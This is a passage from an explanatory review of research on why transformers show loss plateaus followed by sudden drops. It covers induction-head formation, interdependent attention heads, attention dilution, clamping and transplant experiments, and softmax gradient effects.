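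The design has a confound, however. The bigram rule is more useful the more *a* and *b* differ, and their average difference rises from about 0.1 at p = 0 to about 0.5 at p = 1, compared with 1/3 in the original data. Raising p therefore strengthens the bigram signal while it weakens the unigram signal, and either change could speed up learning. A cleaner test would vary how useful unigrams are while keeping the gap in loss between the two rules constant. Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram one.

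A calculation on a simplified transformer with two sets of parameters gives separate support for a delay. The weights v₁, v₂, v₃, … determine how far back the first layer looks, with v₁ for the current token and v₂ for the previous one. A matrix W determines which tokens the second layer treats as matching. The bigram rule needs only v₂ and a W that matches each token with itself. The unigram rule needs only v₁ and a W that treats all tokens alike.

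If all the weights start equal, the first gradient step raises v₁ the most, which moves the first layer towards the unigram rule. The gradient favours v₂ only once W has begun to match each token with itself. When the chains are balanced so that unigram counts are useless, the strong initial push towards v₁ disappears. On this account, the unigram signal pushes the first layer the wrong way rather than just failing to guide the model.

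When trained, the reduced model spends little or no time at the unigram rule, so it is an imperfect guide to the transformer. The calculation also shows that the imbalance that misdirects the first layer helps the second. For long sequences, the main early push on W towards correct matching comes from chains in which one token is more common than the other. Together, the experiment and the calculation make an active delay plausible in this task, but they don't establish how much of the plateau it accounts for.

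### When another strategy helps

Partial solutions do not always delay the full one. Edelman and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 theory by Abbe and colleagues, in which simple partial solutions speed up learning. An experiment with transformers also showed that removing an alternative strategy can lengthen a plateau.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two images with their labels, then a third image to label. One of the first two always shows the same character as the third. The labels of the 12,800 characters stay fixed throughout training, so the model can solve the task in two ways:

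- The in-context strategy uses an induction circuit to find the matching image and copy its label.
- The memory strategy relies on learned associations between characters and labels. It picks out whichever label in the sequence belongs to the third image, regardless of which image that label accompanies.

The in-context strategy appeared first, but the memory strategy gradually replaced it. The two strategies shared most of the second layer. Putting the final second-layer weights into any checkpoint after the initial plateau barely changed the model's behavior. The switch took place in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position.

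The researchers tested whether the memory strategy had helped the in-context strategy form by reassigning the labels in every sequence so that memory was useless. Learning then stalled on a long plateau, although the in-context strategy had appeared quickly on the ordinary data. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the second layer and the output weights at their final values from ordinary training. This result is weak evidence on its own, because those weights had been part of an induction circuit and so supplied half of the solution.

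They therefore repeated the experiment with weights from a model trained on sequences without a matching image, which only the memory strategy can solve. The in-context strategy still formed with weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences, but not with earlier or later ones. This is much better evidence of cooperation, because in-context matching had never been useful to the model that supplied the weights. The researchers suspect that the later weights had become too specialised.

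A fully developed memory strategy had the opposite effect. When Singh and colleagues trained late checkpoints from the memory-only run on ordinary data, the in-context strategy never appeared. When they started from early checkpoints, it appeared for a while and then faded. This is probably because a model that already predicts the labels well has little loss left to reduce, so it gets little gradient for learning a second solution. This resembles the claim that partial solutions remove gradient signal, except that the memory strategy solves the whole task.

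Singh and colleagues captured both effects in a small model with four trainable vectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, whose target values carry an asterisk:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are in place. The in-context strategy uses *a*, the memory strategy uses *d*, and both use *b* and *c*, so progress on the shared parts by either strategy speeds up the other. The constant μ makes the memory strategy better in the long run, while α penalises having *a* and *d* at once. In simulations with a larger *d*, which takes longer to learn, the in-context strategy rises first and then fades. The researchers built the model to reproduce this pattern, but they also used it to predict correctly that the in-context strategy would persist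 if the memory strategy lost its long-run advantage, which they removed by making the matching image identical to the third one.

The memory strategy can solve the whole task and takes longer to learn than the in-context strategy, even though a single attention layer can carry it out, so it is not an easy partial solution like the unigram rule. The Markov-chain and image-labelling results may therefore differ because learning the memory strategy produces a second layer that the induction circuit can use, whereas the unigram rule, in the reduced Markov-chain model, uses different settings in both layers from the bigram rule.

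One could test this by training a model on independent tokens, where unigram counts are the best possible rule, and then switching to the ordinary Markov chains. If the model took longer to learn the bigram rule after the switch than a new model trained on the chains from the start, the unigram rule would be an obstacle. If it took less time, the unigram rule would be a useful step towards the bigram one.

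## Do attention heads that depend on each other delay each other's learning?

An induction circuit needs two heads, a previous-token head and an induction head. The previous-token head lowers the loss only if a later head uses its output, and the induction head has hardly anything to match until the previous-token head works. Each head's gradient therefore scales with the other's progress, just as each weight's gradient in a product of two small weights is proportional to the other weight.

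The analogy leaves open how weak the first signal is, which head moves first and why some tasks have longer plateaus than others.

### Three weights that make an induction circuit

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) answered these questions for a small task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Each sequence contains N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model must give that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors drawn afresh for every sequence, so the model can't solve the task by memorising pairs. A transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs solves it with an induction circuit.

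The theory uses a simplified model. One matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices, there are no value matrices, and each layer stores its output beside the existing hidden state instead of adding it to that state. If items and labels are vectors of D numbers, the model has 28D² parameters, or 7,168 for D = 16. But training changes only 19 independent numbers if all the weights start at zero and every step uses the average gradient over all possible sequences.

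The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way produces sequences that are just as likely as the originals, so the average gradient has no preferred direction. A block of weights that stays the same under every rotation must be a multiple of the identity matrix, so one number is enough to describe it. The same argument applies to the labels and the position vectors, except that some blocks need a second number for the fixed relation between the position vectors of an item and its label.

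When Muşat and colleagues trained the simplified model, three of the 19 numbers became large:

- *p* (for previous token) directs first-layer attention from each label to the item before it.
- *m* (matching) directs second-layer attention from the final item to the label that picked up the same item.
- *c* (copying) passes what the second layer retrieved to the output.

They then trained these three numbers alone, with the other 16 fixed at zero. The loss curve looked almost the same, except that the drop came slightly earlier. So the other 16 don't help the circuit form in this task.

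### Why longer contexts have longer plateaus

With only three weights, one can follow the whole plateau by hand. The model has a squared-error loss, and time is continuous, as in the earlier calculation with products of weights. While attention is still spread almost evenly, the equations reduce to:

dc/dt ≈ (1 − c)/N

dm/dt ≈ c·eᵖ/(2N²)

dp/dt ≈ m·dm/dt

The output weight *c* moves first. Untrained attention averages the context, and the correct label has a weight of 1/(2N) in this average. Outputting the average lowers the loss only from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), but this is enough to give *c* a gradient of order 1/N, and *c* reaches ½ after a time of about 0.7N.

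Matching comes next. The untrained first layer spreads each label's attention evenly over all earlier tokens, so the final label already carries a trace of its own item, with weight 1/(2N − 1). The second layer can start to match on this trace. But it divides its attention among 2N tokens, so slightly strengthening one match moves very little attention, which adds a second factor of order 1/N. The growth rate of *m* is therefore of order 1/N².

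Previous-token attention, *p*, develops last because its growth rate is proportional to the strength of matching, *m*. This means *p* has no gradient until matching has begun, whereas matching can begin while the first layer is still untrained.

Muşat and colleagues proved that the weights pass ½ in this order, with *c* doing so after a time of order N and the other two after times of order N². Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the time the other two take, and their simulations match this.

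They describe the last step as quick, because *p* has a strong gradient once the other two weights are in place. The equations support this only for the end of the process. If N is very large, they give:

| Time | *m* | *p* | First-layer attention from the final label to its item, relative to an untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96N² | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1.71N² | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
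| 2.39N² | 2 | 2 | 7 times |
| 2.50N² | 3 | 4.5 | 90 times |

By the theorem's definition, the circuit has emerged in the second row, where all three weights have reached ½. But attention has barely changed by then. With 100 pairs, the final item attends to the correct label only 0.8% more than to any other token, and the loss is still flat. The loss drops suddenly near 2.5N², so the drop also follows the quadratic law but comes well after the point the theorem describes.

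In the same equations, the loss would drop after a time of roughly 2N instead of 2.5N² if the first layer worked perfectly from the start. With N = 100 pairs, that is about 200 units of time instead of 25,000, so most of the wait is due to the dependence between the layers.

This plateau also differs from one caused by a saddle point at zero. Gradient descent on a pure product of weights never moves if it starts at exactly zero. Here all the weights start at zero, but training still leaves the plateau because untrained attention is spread evenly across tokens rather than being zero. The length of the plateau depends on how many tokens compete for attention, not on the initial scale of the weights.

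The quadratic law needs several more assumptions:

- Only *p*, *m* and *c* can change. The experiment supports this restriction, but the proof takes it for granted.
- All items, labels and position vectors are at right angles to one another, which requires D to be at least 2N.
- The final item always belongs to the last pair.
- No token can attend to itself.

The third assumption makes matching easier. If the final item could come from any pair, all the labels after the correct one would also carry a fainter trace of that item, and the second layer would have to tell these traces apart. The simplified architecture also matters, because merging the query and key matrices removes a product that ordinary heads contain. The law describes plain gradient descent, and the wait might grow more slowly with N under Adam, which enlarges small, steady gradients.

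### An early step that the circuit needs

Squared error always rewards the model for outputting an average of the context. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) used a loss without this reward to train a network with two single-head attention layers and an MLP classifier on a similar task. Each sequence had eight pairs, and there were 32 possible labels.

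The model first learned to guess among the labels in the context, which slowly raised its accuracy from about 1/32 towards 1/8. During this phase the first layer attended evenly to all earlier tokens. Then the accuracy jumped, and the first layer began attending to the previous token at the same time as the second layer began attending to the correct label. This happened in all six seeds.

Reddy explained the jump with a simplified loss in which the same three quantities sit inside one another. In the notation used above, the second layer's score for the correct label is

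y = m·eᵖ/(eᵖ + N)

and the score of the correct label over the others in the context is

z = c·(eʸ − 1)/(eʸ + 2N)

Changing *p* has little effect on *y* while *m* is small, and changing *y* has little effect on *z* while *c* is small. In simulations of this loss, *c* rose gradually, and then *m* and *p* rose quickly.

With K possible labels and N pairs in the context, the initial gradient for *c* has size (K − N)/(K(2N + 1)), which is about 0.04 in this experiment. With eight labels and eight pairs, the gradient is zero and the starting point is a true saddle, because every label appears in every context and guessing among the context's labels is no better than guessing among all of them. When Reddy reduced the number of labels to eight, only two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four slowly settled on a worse one. The full network also learned the task reliably only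 when there were more labels than pairs.

Having fewer labels should otherwise make the task easier, so the failures are good evidence that the early guessing phase helps the circuit form. Guessing is a partial solution, but unlike counting tokens in the Markov-chain task, it trains a part that the full solution uses. The simplified loss is a less certain explanation, because Reddy designed it to capture the network's behaviour and left out randomness in training.

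### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Watching several parts of a model improve at once can't show which part delays the others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this with a method they call clamping. They fixed chosen internal signals at their ideal values from the first training step and let the rest of the model learn.

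The set-up was much like the image-labelling experiment with the in-context and memory strategies, except that the labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. The transformers' accuracy stalled at 50%, the level expected from guessing between the two labels in the sequence, and then rose to almost 100% as induction heads formed. For the clamping experiments, the researchers left only one head active in the second layer.

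| Part supplied from the start | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The previous-token attention pattern, in one head | Almost the same |
| The whole previous-token step, including what it writes | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
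| The previous-token step and copying | A nearly smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | A smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact to produce the plateau: the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two. A product of three trainable vectors behaves the same way. If one vector starts at its final value, there is still a plateau, but if two do, the third learns without a plateau.

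Every clamp supplies some of the solution, so faster learning alone would prove little. The shape of the loss curve is stronger evidence. The loss had no plateau when the model learned copying alone and almost none when it learned matching alone, so neither part's own difficulty explains the original plateau. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers did not report clamping an irrelevant signal to the same degree, and because their clamp on the previous-token step made the remaining task a little easier by keeping the item and label information in separate places.

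Adding more characters to the data slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Each change delayed the loss drop in the full model. This further supports the idea that the drop requires all the parts, so a delay in any one of them delays the drop.

A perfect previous-token pattern made almost no difference in the second row of the table, but this is weak evidence against the dependence account because the sequences contained only two pairs. The second label has at most four positions to read from, so an untrained first layer already gives its item about a quarter of the attention. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, the weak link between the layers causes a long delay only when N is large. Clamping the same pattern in sequences with dozens of pairs would therefore be a much stronger test.

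The clamping experiments also revealed a dependence that those equations leave out. Singh and colleagues first tried to supply the previous-token step by copying first-layer weights from a fully trained model. The second layer learned much faster when the weights came from a model with the same seed than from one with a different seed. Two first layers can carry out the same step but write the result in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which directions to read. The simplified model of Muşat and colleagues avoids this problem because each layer's output has its own fixed place.

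Heads that do the same job, by contrast, seem to speed each other up. The loss dropped earlier with all eight second-layer heads active than with any one alone, although each could learn the task. After training, removing any single head lowered accuracy by at most about 1%. But forcing every first-layer head to read from the previous token slowed learning severely. The researchers suspect that some of those heads normally help with copying.

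Olsson and colleagues added smeared keys to their language models, blending each key with the previous one. This change acts on the same link between the layers. It probably made in-context learning appear earlier because the blend supplies information about the previous token at a usable strength. Unless the trainable mixing weight starts at an extreme, a large share of each key comes from the previous position at the first training step, whereas an untrained first layer supplies a share of order 1/N.

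This result is consistent with the dependence account but doesn't rule out other explanations, because in-context learning would also appear sooner if the previous-token step were slow to learn for reasons unrelated to dependence between heads. Olsson and colleagues used the experiment mainly to test whether induction heads produce in-context learning, and rated it as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

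### Which head forms first?

The theorem puts previous-token attention last, but a study of a language model found the opposite order. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) followed a two-layer transformer trained on text and divided its training into stages:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
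| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed in the first layer |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer, and the gain from context rose |

Some of the conflict comes from the way each study decides that a head has formed. Muşat and colleagues use the size of a weight, whereas the language-model study scores the attention itself. The two criteria can give opposite orders in the same model. Dividing the exact equation for *p* by the one for *m* and integrating gives

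m²/2 = p + (eᵖ − 1)/(2N − 2)

From this one can work out how far the second layer has come when the final label gives half of its first-layer attention to its own item:

| Number of pairs | Second-layer attention to the correct label at that point |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 100 | 3% |

With 100 pairs, someone who scored attention would conclude that the previous-token head formed first. The weight *p* passes ½ after *m* does, but it then grows until the first layer is working well, while the second layer still attends almost evenly. With two or eight pairs, the two patterns appear closer together, much as they did in Reddy's network. The disagreement about which head forms first therefore comes partly from using different thresholds.

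Thresholds don't explain the size of the gap, though. In the equations with 100 pairs, once first-layer attention passes 50%, second-layer attention to the correct label does too within 1% of the total wait. In the language model, the two stages together took more than 10,000 steps.

The training data are a better explanation for that. In the item-label task, an item reveals nothing about its random label, so reading from the previous token is useless until the second layer can use the result. In text, it helps straight away, because the last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports that some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token in the second stage, while the model was learning common short sequences. If those sequences gave previous-token heads a gradient that didn't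 depend on the induction heads, then the dependence in the language model ran in only one direction. One could check this by adding fixed two-token patterns to the item-label task and seeing whether the previous-token head then forms well before the induction head.

The language model also shows signs of an order closer to the theoretical one. In the second stage, before either kind of head had a clear attention pattern, the heads that would later form the circuit had begun to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream. This would be expected if the second layer began to match on traces from a barely trained first layer. The evidence is indirect because the study calculated this connection from the weights. Singh and colleagues found similar scores noisier than direct interventions on a head's output.

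Other measures make the order even less clear. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked how strongly each part of a two-layer model responded to small changes in the training data. For text with repeated patterns, the response in both layers began to rise slowly around step 2,000, and the rise sped up before step 10,000. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measured the complexity of individual heads and found that two induction heads in the same model developed several thousand steps apart. A single formation time for "the induction head" can therefore be misleading when a model has several.

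Differences in architecture probably matter as well, but none of these studies isolates their effect. The theory assumes one head per layer, with weights that start at zero. A language model has many heads whose weights start at random values, so one of them may slightly favour the previous token from the beginning and give the second layer a stronger signal.

### Plateaus without a second head

Loss can plateau without dependence between heads. The transformer that Gopalani and Hu trained on the moving-window sum had one layer with one head, and its loss still stalled and then dropped. Attention isn't necessary either. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and has no attention heads, on artificial sequences with repeated names. Its training curve differed somewhat from a transformer's but had a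 similar abrupt transition, and the two networks ended with nearly the same loss at each position in the sequence.

In both cases, weights can still depend on each other. On the moving-window sum, the MLP can learn to add two numbers only if the head delivers them. Attending to those numbers lowers the loss only if the head's value and output matrices pass them on and the MLP can use them. The attention scores also depend on queries and keys that have to match each other. These parts scale one another's gradients just as two heads do, so the argument still holds if it is about multiplied components in general rather than heads in particular. But the general argument does not predict which component will learn slowest, and that component may account for most of the plateau.

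## Is the right attention pattern the slow part to learn?

Even when components scale each other's gradients, one can be harder to learn than the others and account for most of the plateau. In many tasks, that component is most likely the attention pattern. Giving a model the correct pattern usually removes the plateau, while giving it other finished components often does not. These results identify attention as the bottleneck but don't explain why it takes so long to learn.

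### How even attention weakens the signal

An untrained head usually spreads its attention almost evenly. If only one of T tokens matters, that token gets a weight of about 1/T, and the other tokens add noise. The model therefore gains little from either processing the relevant token correctly or attending to it slightly more.

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for a very simple task. Each sequence is T vectors of d random numbers, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model averages the vectors with its attention weights and multiplies the result by a trainable matrix. The attention scores are T trainable numbers, so there are no queries or keys.

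Under mild assumptions, two numbers describe the whole of training. The first, *w*, measures the progress of the matrix and rises from 0 to √d. The other, *a*, is the last token's attention score minus the score of any other token, and also starts at 0. While the loss is flat, they follow approximately

dw/dt = α/√d

da/dt = αw/√d

where α ≈ eᵃ/T is the attention weight on the last token. Only *w* moves at first, because attending to the right token is useless until the matrix can do something with it. After that, growth in either number speeds up the other.

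With T = 512 and d = 64, the equations give a wait of more than 5,000 units of time, and nearly all the change in attention comes at the very end. After 90% of the wait, the attention weight on the last token has risen only from 0.2% to about 0.8%, and the loss has fallen by about 0.3%.

The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d. In simulations, Zucchet and colleagues found that it grew as T^0.99 d^0.49, so doubling the sequence length T roughly doubles the plateau. Since both numbers start at zero, the initial scale of the weights does not affect the plateau's length.

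The exponents changed in a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, where the relevant token carried a marker and could appear anywhere, and the plateau grew as d^1.29 T^0.80. Plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam and more sensitive to task difficulty. The theory therefore predicts which changes lengthen the plateau, but not by how much.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on a recall task much like the item-label task, but with tokens from a fixed vocabulary instead of random vectors. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it take almost five times as long. They suggest that the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two sparse patterns together. The exponent is also close to the exponent of 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived for their three-weight model.

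### Repeated data shorten the wait

If dilution causes the delay, giving the relevant token more weight under even attention should shorten the plateau without showing the model where to attend. Zucchet and colleagues did this by placing B copies of the token in the sequence. In the simple model, the plateau shortened in proportion to B.

They also tried repetition across sequences. With probability p, they replaced the last vector with the same special vector. The theory predicts a plateau proportional to

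T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the plateau is about four times shorter than without repetition. The matrix quickly learns to handle the special vector, which pushes attention toward the last position, and this shift then helps the matrix learn the rest. The plateau was shorter even on test data without repetition. This is good evidence that attention was slow to shift because the matrix had not yet been learned, since the repeated vector makes part of the matrix easier to learn and contains no direct information about where to attend.

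On the recall task, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition led to solutions that didn't generalise. For example, when the queried item appears several times with the same label, the model can output the most frequent label.

### Supplying the pattern on the moving-window sum

The moving-window sum allows a more direct test because the correct pattern is known. Each output needs only one or two of the inputs. Gopalani and Hu defined an attention progress measure as the share of all attention that falls on these positions:

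APM = Σ over correct pairs (i, j) of |Aᵢⱼ| / Σ over all pairs of |Aᵢⱼ|

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight with which position i reads from position j. The measure uses absolute values because linear attention can produce negative weights. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, and was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved.

To find out whether attention controlled the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the weights at the correct positions by a constant, for every output except the first. A factor of 10 made the loss drop earlier, whether they introduced it at the start or at step 25, 50 or 75. Factors of 0.2 and 0.5 made it drop much later. (The repetitive outputs and near-parallel hidden states became milder or lasted longer accordingly.)

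Multiplying a random weight by 10 strengthens the contribution of the relevant tokens and the gradients of their attention scores, but the model still has to learn the correct pattern. Large and small factors have opposite effects, which makes a causal role much more likely. But the intervention changes both the total strength of attention and its distribution. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor would separate the two effects, but Gopalani and Hu do not report that control.

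They also froze some parts of the model at their final values from an earlier run and trained the rest from scratch:

| Parts supplied from the earlier run | Was there a plateau? |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, queries and keys | No |
| Embeddings and the whole attention layer | No, and learning was slightly faster |
| MLP | Yes |
| Embeddings and the final output layer | Yes |

The attention pattern depends on the embeddings, queries and keys, so the researchers had to supply all three. The embeddings alone can't explain the benefit, because the plateau remained when the researchers supplied both the embeddings and the output layer.

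The result for the MLP is harder to interpret. The MLP was trained to read certain directions of the residual stream, and a new attention layer with new embeddings may write to different ones, so supplying the MLP might help less than it seems to.

### What a missing plateau can prove

As in the clamping experiments, a speed-up alone proves little, and the difference between components is more informative. In the simple model of Zucchet and colleagues, one can calculate what supplying each part would do. With T = 512 and d = 64, their equations give:

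| Part supplied | What the loss does |
|---|---|
| None | Stays flat for more than 5,000 units of time, then drops |
| The matrix | Stays flat for about 500 units, then drops |
| The attention pattern | Falls immediately, on a timescale of 64 units |

Both the attention pattern and the matrix contribute to the original plateau, but only attention still plateaus when the other is already correct. Even with a perfect matrix, attention to the relevant token starts at 1/T and grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current size, which is slow at first.

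The moving-window sum shows a similar asymmetry. But to show that attention has its own plateau on this task, one would have to supply every other part of the model and train only attention. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) ran this experiment on a different task in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*.

In one experiment, a small four-layer version of BERT learned to fill in missing entries in 7 × 7 matrices. Each matrix had rank at most 2, so the visible entries contained information about the missing ones. During the plateau, the model copied the visible entries and predicted 0 for the rest. The loss dropped at about step 15,000, when attention heads began to read from entries in the same row or column.

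Attention had contributed almost nothing until then. Forcing every head to attend evenly during the plateau left the error on missing entries at 0.2236. In the fully trained model, the same change raised that error from about 0.013 to 0.218.

The researchers then retrained one component at a time from random values, with all the others fixed in their final state:

| Component retrained | What the loss did |
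|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Fell without a plateau |
| MLPs | Fell without a plateau |
| Attention layers | Plateaued, then dropped before step 15,000 |
| Positional embeddings | Plateaued, then dropped just before step 40,000 |

This is stronger evidence than the experiment on the moving-window sum. Training the attention layers still produced a plateau even though everything that uses their output was ready, so the plateau wasn't just a delay while the MLPs learned. But each head's progress may still have depended on what the other heads had learned, because the experiment retrained all of the attention layers together, including their value matrices.

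The positional embeddings are also part of the attention pattern, since the heads use them to find entries in the same row or column. Learning them alone took more than twice as long as training the whole model, probably because the fixed heads work with only a narrow range of embeddings. In ordinary training, the heads and embeddings can adapt to each other. The time a component takes to learn by itself therefore doesn't measure how much it contributed to the original plateau.

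Gopalani and colleagues inserted the final query, key and value weights into the model from step 4,000, and its error on missing entries did not improve. This seems to contradict the importance of attention, but the transplanted weights probably didn't produce their usual pattern, because the positional embeddings became organised by column only after the loss dropped. They also tested the model without further training, which shows whether its other parts could already use the new weights, but not whether the weights would have helped those parts learn.

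### Imposing later attention patterns on language models

Language models have no single correct attention pattern, so researchers have to take one from later in training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

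In one test, the model saw a string followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. The researchers defined the emergence time as the point in training when the correct token first became the most probable. Emergence time varied widely between seeds at the same model size. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

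In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. The researchers copied one head's attention pattern from the checkpoint after the jump into the same head in the checkpoint before it, leaving everything else unchanged. They did this for each head separately, then copied in the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the correct token's probability most, all at the same time. This recovered most of the improvement.

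The result also held for completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying the recipient in a sentence about two people. In the last task, one head shifted most of its attention from "John" to the correct answer, "Mary".

The experiment shows that, just before the jump, the rest of the model could already use the later attention patterns. It doesn't show how long that had been true, because the two checkpoints were so close together. Imposing the same patterns on much earlier checkpoints would show whether the rest of the model could have used them for most of the plateau.

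In an induction circuit, the induction head relies on information from the previous-token head to attend to the right place. Copying the induction head's attention pattern from a later checkpoint therefore supplies the result of both steps, and the model only has to copy the answer. The finding is compatible with a delay in the attention patterns, but it can't distinguish a pattern that is hard to learn from one that can't form until an earlier layer has developed.

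Another problem is that the researchers selected heads for their effect on the same example they used to measure the improvement. They did check whether different examples led to the same selection. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads selected for two different examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, so some heads mattered repeatedly, but the selection still varied considerably.

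### Some patterns are much harder to find

Dilution explains why longer contexts have longer plateaus, but it doesn't explain all the differences between patterns. Baherwani and colleagues investigated those differences with their matrix task, in which the input is a string of S random bits. Each output bit depends on s of the input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The positions of these s bits stay the same throughout training.

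A transformer with one layer and eight heads learned the output bits one at a time when S was 16 and s was 3. In the drop in loss that the researchers examined most closely, two heads shifted together from roughly even attention to attention concentrated on the relevant bits. Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions removed the plateaus. With s = 8, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but the model with the bonus solved the task in under 1,000.

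The hardest patterns to learn were those that used about half of the input. With 32 bits, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except cases where each output depended on one bit or on all of them. Dilution can't be the only difficulty, because then patterns with more relevant bits should be easier, since evenly spread attention would give those bits a larger combined weight.

The number of possible patterns may explain part of this. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16. The task also gives no partial credit. A model that uses seven of eight relevant bits does no better than guessing, because the missing bit can reverse the answer. A head therefore gets little signal for finding one bit until the model already uses the others.

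The lack of partial credit comes from the task, but a comparison with another architecture suggests that attention adds a difficulty of its own. An MLP-Mixer combines positions through learned weights that don't depend on the tokens. It got no partial credit from the bits either, yet it learned the same task about ten times faster than the transformer, and made progress with 32 bits when the transformer did not. However, it did worse than the transformer on another task, where the transformer could use one relative pattern at every position.

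That task used cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change according to a fixed rule. The next colour of each cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbours, but the model has to infer the rule from earlier rows. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that the plateau lengthened as longer rows increased the context length, and that with 512 cells per row no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus for the correct positions, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length.

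In most cases, changing the number of rules or colours had little effect on the length of the plateau. This is good evidence that the initial wait comes from finding the relevant cells rather than learning the rules. One complication is that the total number of tokens per batch was constant, so longer rows also meant fewer sequences in each training step, and possibly noisier gradients.

More heads helped in both tasks. On the matrix task, even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned quickly. The researchers suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so more heads raise the chance that one finds the right pattern.

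### Does softmax cause the delay?

Softmax offers a more specific explanation for why attention learns slowly. Suppose gᵢ is the amount by which the loss would change if the attention weight on token i rose slightly. With softmax, the gradient for that token's score is

αᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ)

where αᵢ is its current attention weight. A token that gets almost no attention therefore produces almost no gradient, however useful it would be.

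Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, argued that this causes long plateaus in tasks with two steps. One of their tasks used images divided into four parts, two containing digits and two containing items of clothing. If the digits matched, the model had to classify the clothing at the top right, and otherwise the clothing at the bottom left. A vision transformer learned to classify the clothing but chose between the two items at random for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) before its accuracy suddenly jumped. With some random seeds, its accuracy did not jump within 1,000 epochs. A convolutional network of similar size learned both steps immediately.

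Before the improvement, the transformer's attention was spread unevenly over multiple tokens and was mostly on the wrong ones. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made parts of the gradient for the key and value matrices very small. Raising the learning rate did not help, because other parts of the gradient were already large.

They tested the explanation by changing the softmax. One change divided the scores by their standard deviation whenever they were too similar, which made the differences in attention larger. Another began training with sharper attention and gradually returned it to normal. Both made learning faster and more reliable, and the approach also made a sudden improvement happen earlier in a language model trained on Wikipedia. Neither change specifies which tokens are relevant, so it is harder to object that the researchers supplied the answer.

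The loss on the moving-window sum also plateaus with linear attention, though, so softmax is not necessary for a plateau. In linear attention, the score is the attention weight, so the score's gradient doesn't contain the factor αᵢ.

Gopalani and colleagues also object that a shorter plateau does not explain why the eventual drop is so sharp. The softmax gradient may explain the sharpness, because it grows as the relevant token gains attention, which accelerates learning. In models without softmax, the acceleration has to come from the multiplication of queries, keys and values.

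The dilution argument has the same limitation. Only softmax forces attention weights to add up to 1, so in linear attention the relevant tokens do not start with a share of exactly 1/T. Other tokens still add noise, and either number in a modular sum is almost useless without the other. These are possible reasons for the delay on the moving-window sum, but they have not been tested, and Gopalani and Hu leave open why the pattern takes so long to learn.

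### Slow to learn, or last to start?

A component can be learned last without being hard to learn. In the simple model of Zucchet and colleagues, attention starts learning late because it has no gradient until the matrix is partly learned. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar order in a one-layer model of a recall task, where the feed-forward and value weights learn while attention is still nearly uniform.

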